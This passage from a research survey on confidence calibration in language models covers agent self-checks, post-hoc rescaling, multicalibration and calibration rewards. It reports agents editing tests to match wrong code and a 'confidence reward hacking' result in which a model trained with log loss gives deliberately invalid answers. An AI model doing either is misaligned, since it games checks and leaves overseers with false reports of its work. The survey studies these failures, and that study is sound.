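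As with Mei and colleagues' flaw-finding prompt, the lower ECE could come from a general drop in confidence. That seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Gemini's estimates fell more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5), as did Claude's (16 against 8). This would mean the search found real problems, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

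If the prompt only lowers every estimate, a correction after training can do the same. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews and got an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. They don't say which tasks they fitted the correction on and mention no separate test set. If they fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, the 0.01 is weak evidence that the correction works. With an AUROC of only 0.58, the correction would give most tasks an estimate near 35%, and giving every task exactly 35% would produce an ECE of 0 on this set. Platt scaling also leaves the AUROC at 0.58, so it wouldn't help anyone find the bad patches.

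Favoritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so both models' ratings may partly reflect the quality of its patches.

### Before and after answering a question

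On ordinary questions, the later estimate is usually better. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident they were before they attempted each question, then asked again after showing them the question with their answer. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
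|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

AUROC rose in five of the six rows. Claude's gain on mathematics was the largest, with its confidence no better than guessing before it solved the problems and fairly good afterwards. Calibration on trivia hardly changed for either model. Trying to solve a mathematics problem can reveal obstacles that aren't apparent from the question, while writing down a remembered fact may reveal little.

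Claude got worse on logic by both measures. The rise in ECE is larger than the uncertainty in the two figures, but the fall in AUROC could be due to chance. Kale suggests that writing out reasoning can create false certainty. But the experiment limited responses to 450 tokens, so it provides little evidence about long reasoning traces. The limit may also have cut off some solutions before they reached an answer, which would lower accuracy and could raise ECE if confidence stayed high.

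Both models were less well calibrated on questions about local knowledge. On 201 questions written from Marathi-language news reports, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.421 before answering and 0.287 afterwards, and Claude's was 0.378 and 0.255. Translating the original questions into Marathi changed ECE by at most about 0.05, so the language wasn't the main difficulty.

The pattern on ordinary questions also holds for open models. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale tested 1,800 questions per subject and found that the models' stated confidence was better after answering than before in nearly all settings. Most gains were modest, and the largest were again in mathematics.

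These results are compatible with the coding experiment, because a judge can read a short solution from beginning to end but would find a hundred changed lines hard to assess without running them.

### When an agent's confidence becomes useful

An agent can also report its confidence as it works. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long agent runs, compares confidence at the last step with the average over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points in runs that ended correctly and fell by 6 points in the others. The two groups diverged late in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper suggests this happens because agents often switch between lines of search, so early confidence may refer to a path that the agent later abandons.

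This is hard to measure properly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target at each step as the probability that the whole run will succeed, since many different steps can lead to success. It warns that a single score over all steps mixes the agent's ability to predict the outcome with the difficulty of the task and the length of the run. If long runs usually fail, an agent that lowers its confidence by one point at every step would have a good AUROC over all steps even if it never noticed a mistake.

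AUROC also doesn't detect badly scaled probabilities. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that rescaling the confidence of agents on one benchmark changed AUROC by only 0.3 standard errors but changed a proper score for the whole run by 43 standard errors.

### Errors that survive an agent's own checks

Agents that can run code have better evidence than a judge who only reads it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied how well ten models use that evidence on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs per task:

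1. Three language models read the record of each run and mark the first point at which a complete solution exists.
2. The researchers replay the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and run the official tests, which show whether this first solution is right.
3. The language models also classify the agent's first round of checks as exposing an error, exposing none, or giving no usable result.
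4. The official tests on the final solution show whether the agent repaired the error.

In one run, an agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first version looked finished, but the proof checker rejected one line. The agent used the error message to correct the line, and the second version passed.

Agents checked their work this way after 99.5% of first solutions, though only 31.9% of those solutions were right. The checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired 49.4% of the exposed errors.

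A passed check is therefore much weaker evidence than a failed one. Of 1,000 first solutions, about 319 are right and 681 wrong. The checks pass 90% of the right ones, or 288, but also about 263 of the wrong ones. A solution that passes is right only about half the time (Luo and colleagues report 51.5%), while a reported error is real 92.7% of the time.

Accuracy still rose from 31.9% to 57.3% by the end of the runs. Multiplying the rates for each model suggests that repairs after the first round of checks account for 18 or 19 points of this 25-point gain. Most of the rest probably comes from later rounds, so the agents eventually find more than 61.4% of their errors.

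The strongest models detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired more of the ones they detected. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its errors and repaired 75.5% of those, while Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, detected 69.8% and repaired 23.7%. Stronger models probably detect a smaller share because they make fewer obvious mistakes, so a higher share of their errors are subtle. All of these figures depend on labels assigned by models, which matched human labels in 77% to 87% of cases on a set of only 20 runs.

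Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model checked and repaired the smaller model's own solutions. Success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On average, 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the models did afterwards. Kang and colleagues also found that training on reflections improves first answers, but in their study this improvement explained nearly all of the gain.

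### Tests that repeat the mistake

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines code for finite element analysis, which simulates how structures bend or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. The researchers collected 249 runs in which an agent submitted code that failed the official evaluation, and had language models label what was wrong with the agent's own checks. One run can have several labels.

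| Weakness in the checks | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases left out | 73.1% | The agent tests only a perfect cube, and the code fails on distorted shapes |
| Only general properties tested | 70.3% | The agent takes the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation of the formula |
| Tests not independent of the code | 28.5% | The code and the expected results misread a material parameter in the same way |
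| Test changed to fit the code | 12.0% | The agent replaces a correct expected value with one that matches its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | An untested edit makes a quantity negative that should be positive |
| Tests too lenient | 4.4% | The allowed error is larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero passes |

The two largest figures are less informative than they seem. When wrong code passes its tests, the tests must have missed something, and the labeling models could see the correct code and the inputs on which the submission failed. Hamdi and colleagues also labeled only failed runs, so nobody knows how common the same weaknesses are in successful ones. The labels are uncertain too, because the three labeling models agreed completely on only 104 runs and a fourth model decided the rest.

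The 28.5% figure is more useful because it reveals errors that rerunning the same tests can't. The tests need expected results from another source, such as a known solution or a tester who reads the specification independently.

Hamdi and colleagues had one model write code and another test it. The tester wrote its tests from the specification, without seeing the source code or the coder's conversation, and decided when to submit. In one run, the coder's solution matched a known result almost exactly for a simple deformation. The tester then tried other loads and shapes, and its feedback led the coder to correct two formulas.

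With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance of succeeding in all three attempts was 88.8%. When each model wrote code in a single response, without being able to run or revise it, the chance was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The study did not test either model as an agent on its own, so the gain could come from running code, from the separate tester, or from both.

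### Actions that the agent never proposes

A check on each proposed action can also miss an action that the agent left out. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a dinner and tell three guests. If the agent cancels the booking and writes to only two guests, each action is correct, but the task is unfinished.

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that such omissions were the most common error for every agent it compared on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The paper's method adds a check whenever the agent is about to change something. The model predicts what the action will achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and then looks for evidence of each one without changing any data. If it confirms a suspicion, the agent has to propose a different action.

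An earlier method, ACCORD, looks for evidence supporting the action. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the new method left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for the same researchers' reimplementation of ACCORD. The new method can catch some omissions because announcing that the task is finished also counts as an action. It rejected that announcement in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9% of those that ended in success. For ACCORD, the figures were 1.8% and 4.1%.

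These figures depend on how the task ended after any correction, so they don't measure the rates of detected errors and false alarms. If a rejection makes the agent notice the third guest and finish the job, the task counts as a success and the rejection adds to the 2.9%.

How the model looks for faults also matters. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model succeeded on 81.6% of the harder tasks when it wrote down its suspicions before testing them, and on 72.7% when it raised them during testing. The success rate was almost the same (72.6%) when it searched for supporting evidence instead. The bug-search prompt in the coding experiment didn't require a fixed list of suspicions, so requiring one might improve it.

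### The earliest useful check for each error

How early a check can be useful depends on when evidence of an error first appears. In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested a check at that point, and "inferred" means the timing follows from how the error arises.

| Error | Earliest useful check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The question contradicts itself | Before reasoning, on the question alone | Measured: four accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of planted contradictions |
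| The model lacks the knowledge | Before reasoning, with a question-only probe | Measured for trivia, where probes rank questions fairly well |
| The reasoning contains a false equation | During reasoning, once the equation is complete | Measured: an algebra checker found one in 22% to 72% of wrong answers |
| The model invents a fact | During reasoning, by looking up the claim | Inferred: Kale found that confidence in such answers still averaged 76% after answering |
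| An agent's action uses a wrong value | Before the action takes effect | Measured: Oh and colleagues had 39% fewer such errors than ACCORD |
| The program fails when run | At the first complete solution | Measured: in Luo and colleagues' study, the first checks exposed 61% of wrong solutions |
| The code and its tests share a mistake | At the first complete solution, with independent tests | Inferred: Hamdi and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of a separate tester |
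| The agent edits the code after the last test | At submission, by running the tests again | Inferred |
| The agent leaves out a required action | When the agent announces that it has finished | Partly measured: Oh and colleagues rejected more announcements in failed tasks, but didn't count the omissions caught |

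## Correcting confidence after training

If a model's confidence is too high in a regular way, someone can measure the excess and subtract it. Post-hoc calibration does this without changing the model:

1. Collect past answers with their raw confidence, and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Fit a map from raw confidence to the share of answers that are right.
3. Apply the map to the confidence of every new answer.

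A fair test needs marked answers that were not used in the fitting. It is unclear whether the rescaled coding-agent estimates in the last section were tested this way.

### Three maps

Two of the standard maps work on the logit of the confidence, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The logit is 0 at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The function σ turns it back into a probability.

Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017, divides the logit by a single number T:

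corrected = σ(logit(p) / T)

In temperature scaling, a T above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5. T is fitted to answers marked right or wrong, and is separate from the temperature used in sampling.

Platt scaling has a slope a and an intercept b. John Platt introduced it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores aren't probabilities:

corrected = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

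Suppose the fit gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1, and the model states a confidence of 0.92. The logit is log(0.92 / 0.08) = 2.44, which the map changes to 0.5 × 2.44 − 1 = 0.22, so the corrected confidence is σ(0.22), or about 0.56. The same map turns 0.99 into 0.79 and 0.70 into 0.36. A stated confidence of 1 has an infinite logit, so it needs a cap, such as 0.99, before the calculation.

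Temperature scaling couldn't make this correction to 0.70. It leaves 0.5 unchanged, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however large T is.

Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan applied to classifier scores in 2002, assumes only that the corrected confidence never falls as the raw confidence rises. For example, a model might give ten answers at each of the confidences 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and get 3, 5, 4 and 7 of them right. Accuracy drops from 0.5 at confidence 0.7 to 0.4 at confidence 0.8, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their joint accuracy, 0.45. The corrected confidences are 0.3, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.7.

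### What rescaling can't change

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope leave AUROC unchanged because they are strictly increasing maps, which keep the order of the answers, including ties. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it merges groups, which creates new ties. If wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones, Platt scaling can fit a negative slope, which reverses the order and turns an AUROC of 0.40, for example, into 0.60.

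The Brier score does improve, but only in part. Put all answers with the same confidence pₘ in one group, and let aₘ be the accuracy in that group and ā the accuracy overall. Then

Brier = Σₘ (nₘ / N)(pₘ − aₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ / N)(aₘ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first term, calibration, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second, resolution, is large when the groups differ in accuracy, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right.

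The table splits the scores of estimators A and B from the earlier example, where 80 of 100 answers were right. It also adds an estimator that is always certain.

| Estimator | Calibration part | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Brier after perfect rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A, always 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B, 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.074 | 0.070 |

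Perfect rescaling removes the calibration part and nothing else. The always-certain estimator gains the most and still ends up far behind B.

### Near-zero ECE from an almost constant score

Real confidence scores can behave like the always-certain estimator. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models that read another model's hidden states and describe them in words. In the test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and the oracle had to name the word. The oracle made 300 guesses for each of 20 words, and marking them needed no judgment.

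The table shows three kinds of confidence for the oracle built on Qwen3-8B, which was right about 41% of the time. The random split used half of the guesses to fit the calibrator and the other half to test it. The split by word used ten words for fitting and the other ten for testing.

| Confidence | AUROC, all guesses | ECE, random split | After Platt scaling | ECE, unseen words | After Platt scaling |
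|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.009 | 0.691 | 0.219 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.840 | 0.258 | 0.018 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.829 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.094 |

On the random split, the stated confidence has the lowest ECE of the three after Platt scaling, although it barely separates right guesses from wrong ones. The oracle stated a confidence near 100% almost every time, and the scaling changed those values to the average accuracy.

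The Brier score shows the difference. Its uncertainty part is 0.414 × 0.586 = 0.243, which is also the score for stating 41% every time. Its calibration part is at least the square of the ECE, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. For the stated number, subtracting 0.582² from the raw Brier score of 0.580 leaves 0.24, about the same as always stating 41%. The probability of the answer starts at 0.246, which looks no better, but perfect rescaling would bring it to 0.18 or lower.

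Torrielli and colleagues write that all four of their calibrators brought nearly every ECE close to zero on the random split. (The fourth, beta calibration, resembles Platt scaling but treats values near 0 and near 1 separately.) But in their tables, the model's stated confidence still has an ECE of 0.241 after temperature scaling. This is expected, because temperature scaling can't lower a confidence of 0.99 below 0.5, and only 41% of the guesses are right.

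### Unseen words

All the corrections worked less well on unseen words, and agreement among samples was better calibrated without Platt scaling than with it. The stated confidence seems to have done so badly because the oracle was right more often on the words used for fitting than on the test words. It gave near certainty each time, so its raw ECE of 0.691 means that it was right on about 31% of the test guesses. Its accuracy over all 20 words was 41%, so it must have been right about 52% of the time on the ten words used for fitting. The fitted map therefore gave about 52% confidence to guesses that were right 31% of the time, and this 21-point gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE of 0.219.

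The same calculation casts doubt on whether the best result shows successful transfer. For the oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the stated number on unseen words from 0.740 to 0.035. But the oracle's accuracy on the two sets of words differed by only about 3 points, so almost any map that returned the average accuracy would also have produced a low ECE. Torrielli and colleagues split the words only once, and a different draw of ten words could have changed which oracle seemed to transfer well.

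A random split shows how well a correction performs on more answers of the same kind. Someone who plans to use the correction on new topics should hold out whole topics for testing.

### Errors that cancel

A correction can also go wrong on familiar questions. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to 50 history answers, 90% of which are right, and to 50 law answers, 50% of which are right. Overall accuracy at 0.9 is 70%, so any of the three maps would lower 0.9 towards 0.7. At 0.7, ECE is zero, but the confidence is now 20 points too low for the history answers, where it had been correct, and still 20 points too high for the law answers.

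Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such regions without choosing topics in advance. They trained a small network that reads a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and places each question at a point in space. The estimated error at a point x is a weighted average over the questions near it:

δ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here cᵢ and pᵢ are the outcome and the confidence, as in the Brier score, and the weights wᵢ shrink with distance. A negative δ indicates overconfidence and a positive δ indicates underconfidence. Training arranges the questions so that the δ values are as far from zero as possible, which separates overconfident answers from underconfident ones whose errors would otherwise cancel. A penalty on sparse neighborhoods keeps the network from isolating single questions and fitting noise.

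They applied this to 12 models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall. Those regions held 41% of the test questions on average.

A search for bad regions can find some by luck. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels for six combinations and repeated the whole search. For a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model on human preference judgments, the gap was 0.117 with the real labels and 0.000 with the shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on the same data, the figures were 0.135 and 0.063, so the search alone can produce almost half of a gap that size.

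Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often worsened it on questions where the original confidence was about right, as in the history example. Adjusting each confidence by the local error δ improved calibration in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions and did not worsen it elsewhere. The test covered only base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. Nobody has yet run the same search on reasoning models that write a trace before answering.

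### Calibrating within groups

A corrector that uses more than the raw score can treat the history and law answers differently, so it can improve resolution and AUROC as well as calibration. The probes and trace-reading classifiers described earlier can serve as such correctors. The next section compares these trained classifiers with rewards for calibration.

Another approach, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups, which may overlap. Earlier work on language models used topics as the groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, add groups based on the reasoning trace. Another language model reads each trace and answers fixed questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or considers several plausible answers.

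The fitting procedure repeats one step. It looks at every combination of a group and a confidence value and computes

(share of all answers in the combination) × (confidence − accuracy)²

It then takes the combination with the largest value and replaces the confidence there with the accuracy. Each replacement lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly that value. The procedure stops when every group's remaining error is within a chosen tolerance.

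A predictor calibrated by topic can miss differences in accuracy within a topic, as one result for Qwen3-8B shows. On computer-security questions where such a predictor assigned 70% to 80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning trace considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the other 53 responses. These percentages imply a total of about 87 responses. Using each subgroup's accuracy as its confidence would reduce their Brier score from about 0.19 to 0.15, almost entirely through better resolution.

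The next table gives Brier scores on questions held back from fitting. "One map" replaces each raw confidence with the accuracy of all answers in its bin.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One map | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Trace groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
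| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding trace groups to the topic groups lowers the score by 4.5% to 15.0%. But the single map alone achieves 65% to 86% of the total improvement, so it is a sensible first step. Once the trace groups are in place, the topic groups add almost nothing on three of the four datasets, the exception being PopQA, which consists of short factual questions.

The method requires only that the labels correlate with errors, whether or not the trace shows the model's real reasoning. The corrected score is never used as a training reward, so it doesn't train the model to change how its traces look.

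But adding groups doesn't guarantee a better predictor. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case with three equally common questions, true success rates of 1, 0 and 0.6, and starting scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With one group containing the first two questions, the procedure ends with scores of 1, 0 and 0.2. If a group containing all three is added, the most valuable first replacement raises both scores of 0.2 to 0.8. All three questions then share one score, and the procedure stops because the remaining error is within a loose tolerance. The resulting Brier score is 0.32, worse than the 0.13 reached with one group.

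### Using the consistency of the reasoning

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainUQ*, correct confidence with evidence about whether the steps support the conclusion. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and the system splits it into separate claims and a conclusion.
2. A small network reads the model's hidden states and gives a raw confidence in the conclusion.
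3. A judge, a separate model with 24 billion parameters, marks whether each claim has support in the context, fits the earlier steps and helps the conclusion.
4. A logistic regression combines the raw confidence with the judge's marks, token probabilities and other statistics of the trace.
5. The system mixes this result with a correction based on the raw confidence alone. The weights differ between score ranges, and a final isotonic regression adjusts the mixture.

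| Dataset | ECE, isotonic | ECE, ChainUQ | Brier, isotonic | Brier, ChainUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The abstract advertises a reduction in ECE of up to 45%, which is the change from 0.020 to 0.011. The drop in the Brier score on HotpotQA is far more impressive. With so little calibration error left to remove, most of it must come from better resolution. (Yu and colleagues compute ECE on the larger of p and 1 − p, so these values aren't comparable with others in this report.)

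The corrector may partly be predicting how the judge will mark the final answer instead of whether that answer is correct. On HotpotQA, MuSiQue and bAbI, the judge that marks the steps also marks the final answer. On StrategyQA, where a simple text comparison is used instead, the Brier score hardly improves. But StrategyQA also leaves less room for improvement, since the model gets most of its questions right. Marking the HotpotQA answers with a different judge, or by hand, would help to show whether the improvement depends on the judge.

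The method transfers "without additional fine-tuning" only in the sense that the network from step 2 stays fixed. Yu and colleagues still refit the corrector on marked answers from each new dataset.

### What a correction costs

| Corrector | Needed for fitting | Needed for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Platt or isotonic | Marked answers with their confidence | The confidence |
| Local error (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar) | Marked answers and hidden states | The hidden state and a store of earlier examples |
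| Topic and trace groups (Fedorova and colleagues) | Marked answers in every group | The trace and a model to label it |
| ChainUQ (Yu and colleagues) | Marked answers, hidden states and the judge's marks | Hidden states, token probabilities and the judge |

A more detailed correction needs more marked answers. If a group's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of 13 points, and reducing that to 5 points takes 64 answers. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can pool all the answers. Isotonic regression follows the data more closely, but it can fit chance variation when there are few answers. Correcting ten confidence levels separately for each of twenty topics would take 12,800 answers, with 64 for each of the 200 combinations.

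Users of a commercial model can still rescale its stated confidence, but they can't use the local correction or ChainUQ without access to its hidden states. They also can't use the trace groups if they can't see the full trace.

Each correction is also fitted to one model, one way of asking for confidence and one mix of questions. A new model version or a reworded prompt can change how confidence relates to accuracy, so someone has to mark new answers and check that the correction still works. Trace groups may transfer better than topics, since an expression of doubt can signal an error in any subject. Fedorova and colleagues found that predictors using them transferred fairly well between their four question sets, though each predictor did best on the set it was fitted to.

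## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A correction applied after training can only adjust the confidence a model produces. Developers can instead train the model to state calibrated confidence. This requires a different reward, because the usual one doesn't depend on stated confidence.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Under ordinary RLVR, an answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, and the model isn't penalized for claiming to be 99% sure of it.

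Training also makes successful responses more probable, which raises the model's token probabilities. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got more than half the answers wrong.

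### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add a calibration term to the reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 30% confidence, these rewards are 0.51 and −0.09.

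If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score, the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability p that its answer is correct, and that average is p². Because p² grows with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, stating those probabilities gives average rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. An answer that is certain to be wrong is perfectly calibrated if the model states a confidence of 0, but its reward is 0.

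Damani and colleagues prove this. Their theorem identifies the behavior that earns the most reward but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The calibration term can't be just any proper scoring rule. Log loss, the other common one, would add log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. An honest answer would then earn, on average,

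p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, earns 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. The same is true for any p below about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues produced this behavior in a small experiment. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With log loss, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy and ECE both fell to 0. With the Brier term, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

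Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and give a general condition for avoiding it. If a reward function already favors honest confidence, hacking doesn't increase the model's reward as long as a right answer stated with a confidence near 0 receives at least as much reward as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence.

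RLCR just meets this condition, since a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when stated with zero confidence. If the calibration term had a weight of k, the right answer would earn 1 − k, so with any weight above 1 a model could sometimes earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. With a weight of 2, for example, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. Log loss fails the condition at every weight, because log q has no lower limit.

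It is less clear how often hacking happens in real training. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with log loss on HotpotQA, it kept answering, but its accuracy was slightly lower than RLCR's (59.5% against 62.1%) and its ECE was higher (0.07 against 0.03). Tan and colleagues report that hacking does arise on practical datasets, with the model giving up on only some questions. A fall in average accuracy could easily hide this.

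Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Suppose someone draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. The average score is then exactly RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains the model to state a confidence that works for users with many different thresholds.

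Rewards that avoid hacking still differ in how they penalize mistakes. With one of Tan's rewards, a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 3.6, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. Under both, a model does best by stating its confidence honestly, but models rarely do this exactly. Tan and colleagues report that harsher penalties for overconfidence tend to produce more cautious models.

### RLCR against post-hoc methods

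Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 20,000 HotpotQA questions as the RLVR model described earlier. They compared its stated confidence with several ways of estimating confidence in the RLVR model's answers. The two strongest were classifiers, each a separate 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the whole response and predicts whether the answer is right. One classifier was trained with log loss and the other with squared error. Log loss is safe here because the classifier doesn't choose the answer.

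The last three columns average over six datasets that are unlike the training data.

| Confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, unfamiliar | Brier, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
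| RLVR, log-loss classifier | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, squared-error classifier | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The calibration term reduced accuracy little, if at all. RLCR answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and RLVR 63.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

RLCR is slightly ahead of the classifiers on questions like those used in training. It has the lowest ECE on HotpotQA, but its Brier score is only 0.01 better than the classifiers'. The test questions in the table come with both necessary paragraphs. On a second test set with paragraphs missing, as in training, RLCR's ECE was 0.08 and the classifiers' were 0.13 and 0.12.

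The answer-token probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, and Platt scaling can fix the kind of error behind its high ECE. Damani and colleagues didn't include a rescaled version among their baselines. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.72 would allow a Brier score of about 0.20 after perfect rescaling. The same calculation for RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 gives 0.21, which is what RLCR achieved. The rescaled answer-token probability, which needs the least compute of the methods compared, might therefore have matched RLCR on these questions.

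It probably wouldn't have done so on the questions with missing paragraphs, because rescaling can't close the gap in AUROC there. The answer-token probability had an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.80 for RLCR and 0.77 and 0.79 for the classifiers.

### What carries over to new subjects

The abstract of the RLCR paper emphasizes the results on unfamiliar tasks, where RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 beats the better classifier's 0.24. The results on individual datasets are more mixed. In this table, "log" and "squared" stand for the two classifiers.

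| Questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE, RLCR | ECE, log | ECE, squared | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, log | AUROC, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
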